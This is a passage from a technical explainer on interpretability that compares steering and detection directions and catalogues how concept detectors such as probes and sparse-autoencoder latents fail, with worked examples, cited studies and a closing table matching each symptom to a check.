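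For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was. When both had the same side effect on neutral text, the best detector of truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. But for sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well.

A high detection score can't replace an intervention, because it doesn't reliably predict the effect of steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the best directions for detecting and steering nearly coincide for output format but are about 83 degrees apart for made-up answers, and that the angle doesn't predict how well steering will work. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence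 on a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

### When silencing changes nothing

Suppose the agent goes through a door if either of two groups is active. Silencing either group alone has no effect, but silencing both stops the agent from going through. Silencing each group separately would therefore suggest that the agent uses neither. Setting one group to its door state while the agent faces a blank wall and the other group is inactive would show that the first group can produce the behaviour by itself.

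Later units can also cancel part of a group's contribution. Suppose a group adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to the group by subtracting 1.5. Silencing the group removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 2.5. This is the correct net effect, but it understates what the group itself contributes.

Ahmad and colleagues found many such opposing neurons in four language models that were judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. Later neurons opposed this signal even before any intervention, and their opposition shrank roughly in proportion as the researchers weakened the signal. The researchers conclude that when a network appears to repair itself, the recovery often comes from a reduction in this existing opposition.

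The network may also have genuine backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes taking a small language model and removing, one at a time, ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text. Backup heads then contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying became almost inactive.

The choice of output measure can also make an effect look smaller than it is. In one of Xu's tests, silencing a group of heads raised the model's overall prediction error by only about two standard deviations more than silencing random heads did. But the logit of the correct token fell by more than 50 standard deviations relative to the same controls. Xu suggests that other parts of the model partly compensated for the silenced heads.

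A null result shows only that the intervention did not change the measured output on the inputs tested, at the strength used. If silencing a group changes none of 20 answers, it could still change up to about 14% of answers in general. The choice of prompts also matters, because one of Anthropic's two "green" latents would have seemed irrelevant if the prompts had asked only about grass.

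## How detectors go wrong and how each fault shows

A door detector that misses four doors in ten may have learned from five pictures of the same door, or it may respond to something that often appears beside doors. It's also possible that the layer's activations for doors and archways barely differ, in which case better pictures won't help. All three faults lower recall, so you can't identify the fault from that score alone, but you usually can by looking at the inputs the detector gets wrong.

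### A companion learned in place of the concept

Clay and colleagues advise choosing examples that differ from one another, and add that it's no problem if some of them also show other concepts. That holds only if the concept has enough reliable pairs of its own to fill the definition. In this constructed case, units 1 and 2 fire for doors, and units 3, 4 and 5 fire for the blue orbs that give the player extra time. All five example pictures show a door, and four also show an orb. The five units form exactly ten pairs, the number that Clay and colleagues stored:

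| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Count of each | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two door units | 1 | 5 | 5/41 = 0.12 |
| Two orb units | 3 | 4 | 12/41 = 0.29 |
| One of each | 6 | 4 | 24/41 = 0.59 |

A door without an orb scores 0.12, and an orb without a door scores 0.29. At a threshold of 20%, the detector misses the door and reports the orb as a door. If five units had responded reliably to doors, their ten pairs would each have had a count of 5, and no orb unit would have entered the definition.

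Such a set can occur by chance. If 40% of all door pictures include an orb, about 9% of random sets of five will have an orb in at least four pictures.

Concept activation vectors can also mix up concepts that often appear together. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions when the training pictures come from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, because both mostly appear on men. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), pushing an image generator towards "necktie" therefore also adds facial hair. When a method estimates one concept at a time, each estimate includes whatever the two concepts share, so *ICON decomposition* recommends auditing several concepts together.

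Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can detect an object using only the things that tend to appear with it. They trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object on ResNet50's activations, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. For "horse", they then collected horseless pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to tell these from ordinary horseless pictures. Although the second probes were trained without any pictures of their object, they recognised it with 74% accuracy across the 148 objects, compared with 81% for the original probes.

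They also replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the fall may be due to the pictures looking unnatural. But the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, which suggests that most of the ordinary probes' fall came from relying on the background.

To check for a companion, the researcher can test all four combinations: doors with orbs, doors alone, orbs alone and neither. If the detector misses doors without orbs and gives false alarms on orbs without doors, it probably has this fault. The researcher can fix it by making orbs equally common among the positive and negative examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) similarly recommends taking the positives and negatives for concept vectors from the same class.

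A weak association may do little harm to methods that use negatives. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. For comparison, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a companion present in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives has a correlation of 0.6 with the concept. FCM uses no negatives, so this result does not show that it tolerates weak associations.

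Sometimes the network has learned to link a concept with something that often appears alongside it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searched an image classifier for concepts that are strongly connected to a class but seldom active on pictures of it. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Balanced examples can't remove such a link, because it is in the network's weights. Adding graffiti to a picture and checking whether the output changes would show whether the network relies on it.

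### Examples that are too few or too alike

Five frames from one walk towards a door are hardly more informative than one. A unit that fires on 30% of frames for reasons unrelated to doors has a 0.24% chance of firing on all five if the pictures are independent, but a chance close to 30% if they are near-copies of one frame. A definition built from near-copies therefore includes many units that respond to that room's walls and lighting.

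The resulting detector gives high scores to the five examples it was built from but misses many new doors, and its recall changes a lot when the researcher draws a different five. Plotting recall against the number of examples helps separate the possible causes. If recall is still rising at 20 examples, more examples will help. If it levelled off early at a low value, the extra examples are probably too similar or the fault is elsewhere. To find out which, the researcher can leave out one visual style of the game at a time and test the detector on the missing style.

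More examples don't always stop a detector from picking up a companion either. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the training examples from 10 to 250, ordinary probes kept improving, but the difference in means did not. If a companion appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely changes the average. FCM's counts have the same weakness, since a pair with a count of 99 gets almost as much weight as a pair with a count of 100. Seeking out exceptions works better, for instance by making half of the examples doors without orbs.

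### Data from another source

A detector can pass a test on held-out examples but fail on inputs collected differently. Kantamneni and colleagues describe an SAE latent that seemed to identify mentions of living rooms. Its AUROC was 0.99 on test data from the same source as the training data, but 0.64 on data from a different distribution.

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested such probes on harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did much worse on unfamiliar data, so choosing another layer is unlikely to fix the problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset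 also didn't carry over to another. The paper advises users to reset the threshold and measure false positives on their own data.

Resetting the threshold helps only if the detector still ranks inputs correctly. If AUROC is as high on the new data as on the old but recall or precision has changed, the threshold is wrong, and the researcher can correct it with a modest number of labelled inputs from the new source. If AUROC has fallen too, as with the living-room latent, no threshold will work well, and the researcher has to rebuild the definition with examples from both sources.

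Detectors that binarise activations can fail even earlier, when they decide whether a unit is firing. Suppose a unit counts as firing when its activation exceeds 0.4, its average on the original pictures. If brighter pictures from another source add 0.5 to its activation, the unit fires on nearly every one. Comparing each unit's firing rate on the two sources reveals this fault without any labels, and recomputing the averages on the new pictures may fix it.

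### Concepts without a distinct encoding

FCM can't detect a concept that the layer doesn't encode distinctly, which is probably what happened with keys and key doors in the maze. Clay and colleagues found that the choice of threshold had little effect on performance for these two concepts. This is a useful sign of the fault, because when the scores of positive and negative pictures largely overlap, moving the threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

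This fault is easier to notice than a companion because it lowers accuracy on ordinary test data, while a companion can leave accuracy high. The linear-probe test suggested earlier for keys can confirm the fault, as long as companions are balanced in the labelled examples. If the probe also fails, the concept may be missing from the layer, or a flat boundary may be unable to separate it, for example because it is non-convex. Trying other layers and a more flexible classifier helps distinguish these possibilities.

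### Busy units that enter every definition

Even if the maze network's busiest unit had nothing to do with any of the six concepts, it would have about an 80% chance of firing on at least four of the five examples for one or more of them. When two busy units do this together, they form a pair that provides almost no information about the concept.

In the following constructed case, units 3 and 4 respond to doors, and each fires on 5% of all frames. Unit 9 fires on 55% of frames and unit 20 on 50%. A pair's lift is how often both units fire together on the door examples, divided by how often they would be expected to fire together across all frames if they were independent.

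| Pair | Door examples (of 5) | Expected on all frames | Lift | Rate on doorless frames | Door rate minus doorless rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–20 | 4 | 27.5% | 2.9 | 28% | 0.52 |
| 3–9 | 4 | 2.75% | 29 | 1% | 0.79 |
| 3–4 | 3 | 0.25% | 240 | 0% | 0.60 |

If the researcher ranks pairs by count and keeps the top two, the definition contains 9–20 and 3–9. Ranking by lift, or by how much more often each pair fires with a door than without one, replaces 9–20 with 3–4. Unit 9 stays in the definition through 3–9, but does little harm because unit 3 rarely fires without a door. Lift can overrate rare units, so it's sensible to require a minimum count as well.

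With this fault, the definitions of unrelated concepts contain the same pairs, or several detectors report their concepts on a picture of a blank wall. The researcher can find the shared pairs before running any detector by comparing the stored lists.

### Related concepts that share most of their units

Related concepts often share units for good reason, as the weekdays do in GPT-2 Large. Suppose "Monday" and "Tuesday" each have ten units and share eight of them. A sentence about Tuesday activates all eight shared units, and so 28 of the 45 pairs in the "Monday" definition, for a score of 0.62. A sentence about Monday in which two of the ten units are inactive gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two sentences.

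With this fault, most false alarms come from a single other concept. Zhang and colleagues measured this on artificial data with overlapping concepts. For each concept, they took all the SAE latents that fired on every training example and checked how much of each of the other concepts the group also matched. When the largest of these overlaps was higher, the best group for that concept tended to reach a lower F1 (a rank correlation of about −0.74).

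The overlap also predicted wrong names. When the group matched the whole of another concept, naming the concept's best latents after the concept they fitted best gave the wrong name in at least 80% of cases. In 70–74% of cases, the name was that of the concept with the greatest overlap.

The problem was worse in sparser SAEs. With about two active latents per input, 59% of the concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in Top-K SAEs had the same description as another concept. With about 64 active latents, roughly three-quarters of concepts had a description that contained no other whole concept. A researcher who can't change the SAE can take negative examples from the related concept, or give more weight to the units that the two concepts don't share. If an input can show only one of the concepts, running both detectors and accepting the higher score also works.

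### One concept with several states

Averaging relies on a concept producing roughly the same activity each time. Wu and colleagues warn that population averaging may work less well when a network uses different patterns for a concept in different contexts. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences that contained the "words" ABCD and CDAB. CD ends the first word and begins the second, so the network has to predict different letters after it depending on the word. The trained network's activity had a more varied set of recurring patterns than an untrained network's, which suggests that training had created separate states for different contexts.

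Population averaging can fail when a word produces two opposite activation patterns. Suppose two units have activations (1, −1) on half of the word's occurrences and (−1, 1) on the other half. Their mean is (0, 0). With a tolerance of 2, the method keeps both units and sets the radius to (1 + 1)/2 = 1. An input with activations (0, 0) is then a perfect match, although it resembles none of the examples. With a tolerance below 1, the method keeps neither unit, so it produces no definition.

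FCM can store pairs for several states, but the states share the weight. If a concept has six equally common states with no pairs in common, a perfect example of one state scores 1/6, or about 17%, and fails at a threshold of 20%.

A single definition can fail when a concept's examples fall into groups that activate different units. An empty definition, or one whose closest matches aren't examples of the concept, suggests this fault. Plotting each unit's activations over the examples may show two or more separate peaks, and clustering the examples may show distinct groups. The remedy is to build a definition for each group and report the concept when any definition matches.

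### Concepts that make units fall silent

A detector that counts only firing can't use a unit that a concept switches off. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues found in *What is Missing?* (2026) that such units are common in image classifiers. They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation.

This takes only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and something else that keeps the second unit active. Suppose a unit computes 2 × (red fur) − 3 × (spaniel snout):

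| Picture | Red fur | Spaniel snout | Sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Spaniel | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures that activate this unit most would show setters, and they wouldn't show that spaniels suppress it. The unit outputs 0 for both the spaniel and the car, so only the sum before ReLU, not the on-off state, shows whether a concept suppressed the unit or the unit had nothing to respond to.

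To test real classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each unit in a late layer. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each picture and measured the unit's average activation again. The patches were random, or were those that activated the unit most or least:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
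| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches reduced the average by 65% in VGG19 and 81% in ResNet50 compared with random patches, so covering up part of the picture can't explain the effect. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer, they also reduced it, but by much less.

The researchers also tried patches of concepts that an earlier method had labelled "NOT" for a unit, meaning that the unit's active area didn't overlap them. These patches had no more effect than random ones. A concept that is missing from the pictures that activate a unit most strongly doesn't necessarily suppress the unit. Testing whether it does requires changing the input.

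Several units in ResNet50 seemed to help distinguish similar classes. One unit that mattered for Border collies responded to patterns typical of that breed and was suppressed by those typical of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This evidence comes from a handful of cases that the researchers interpreted by eye.

The finding has two consequences for a door detector. First, if doors switch off a unit that is otherwise usually active, FCM doesn't use that evidence, though RDR and linear probes can. Second, if windows suppress some of the units that normally fire for doors, the detector will miss doors that are next to windows. This second fault shows up as misses that occur mainly when one particular other thing is present. To check for it, the researcher can paste a window into pictures that the detector gets right and see whether the units' sums fall further than with a random patch. If it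 isn't obvious what is suppressing the units, the researcher can look for the inputs that give each unit its lowest sum.

A network that treats absence as evidence can also complicate the repair of a companion fault. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on pictures in which all the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, appeared with a colourful patch. They then penalised the classifier for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. Accuracy on pictures without patches rose from 51% to 77%. But when they put patches on the malignant pictures instead, the classifier recognised only 17% of them, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised accuracy on pictures without patches to 81%, the same as for a classifier trained without the bias, but the classifier still recognised only 43% of the malignant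 lesions with patches.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

A group found without labels may appear to have a clear meaning that disappears on other data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) called this the "interpretability illusion" in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They examined the sentences that most activated single units in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about dated historical events, and in novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

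Two people looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units and 33 random directions. Both found one for 80% of the units and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The units were outputs of a layer, not activations inside an MLP, so there was less reason to expect single units to match concepts.

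Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each dataset occupied its own region of activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differed from one dataset to the next. Similar sentences lay close together, so the extreme ones tended to have something in common whether or not the unit encoded it. And some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others. A few unusual sentences also dominated the results, with the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest taking 48% of the places in the units' top tens.

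Some meanings held across datasets. The researchers divided each unit's activations into five bands and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

Later evidence on whether a feature's meaning carries over to new data is mixed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers had identified in a model's activity on chats but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. A more encouraging case, from *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is an SAE latent in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to respond to made-up content. Its strongest examples in a separate collection of chats fitted the same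 description. A language model given the description also predicted the latent's activations with a correlation of 0.67, but that test used only 24 cases, all from the original dataset, so it adds little evidence that the meaning carries over.

A researcher can check a group's name by listing the group's strongest inputs separately for each of several datasets. If the lists suggest different concepts, the researcher can limit the name to the dataset where it works or look for a broader description that covers them all. A quicker check is to count how many sources the strongest inputs come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for units that promote a particular next word, and the top examples for each unit came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text.

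Comparing activation sizes across datasets also helps. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top-ten activations from two datasets covered overlapping ranges in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, a single activation threshold could include one dataset's top examples and exclude all of the other's.

### Names that fit only the strongest examples

A name can also be wrong within a single dataset. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE latent whose published name was web development instructions. New texts written to fit that name didn't activate it at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another latent was named third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both names fit the top examples but were far too broad.

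Weaker activations need a separate check. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and a language model tried to pick the one text in a set that didn't activate a given latent, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the latents. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% even when the examples came from the lower tenths of the activation range. That result covers only the most interpretable latents, so a researcher can't assume that an average latent has the same meaning throughout its range.

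A name may pass a test on new examples and still miss what the group represents. In the first-letter tests of Zhang and colleagues, the SAE latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A written rule for when it fires scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The latent seemed to respond to a "b" near the start of a token, not just to a "b" as the first letter.

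Some groups have no meaning. *DECODE* (2026) distinguishes badly named latents from those with what it calls noisy activation, which fire on a mixture of examples without a coherent pattern. If several people can't find a pattern at any level of activation, the researcher should split the group or discard it, because a better name won't help.

### From symptom to check

A detector can have several faults at once, and correcting one may expose another. Checks that need no new labels, such as comparing firing rates and stored definitions, are the easiest to try first.

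| Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the concept when a frequent companion is absent, and reports it when only the companion is present | Companion learned instead | Test all four combinations of concept and companion |
| High scores on its own examples, low recall on new ones, and results that vary between draws | Too few or too similar examples | Plot recall against the number of examples, and leave out one source at a time |
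| AUROC holds on new data, but recall or precision changes | Threshold or firing levels don't suit the new source | Compare firing rates, then reset the levels and threshold |
| AUROC falls on new data | Definition depends on the original source | Rebuild with examples from both sources and test on a third |
| Poor results at every threshold, even on familiar data | Concept not encoded distinctly | Train a linear probe with many labels, then try other layers |
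| Unrelated concepts have the same pairs in their definitions | Busy units | Rank pairs by lift or against negatives |
| Most false alarms come from one similar concept | Shared units | Compare the two definitions and test the unshared units |
| Empty definition, or closest matches that aren't examples | Several states | Cluster the examples and plot each unit's activations |
| Misses the concept mainly when one other thing is present | Units that the other thing suppresses | Add it to pictures and measure the sums before ReLU |
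| Clear meaning on one dataset, a different one on another | Interpretability illusion | List the strongest inputs for each dataset separately |
| Texts written to fit the name don't activate the group | Wrong or overly broad name | Rename from a range of activation levels and test on new inputs |
| No pattern at any level of activation | Group without a coherent meaning | Have several people look for a pattern, with random inputs as a control |
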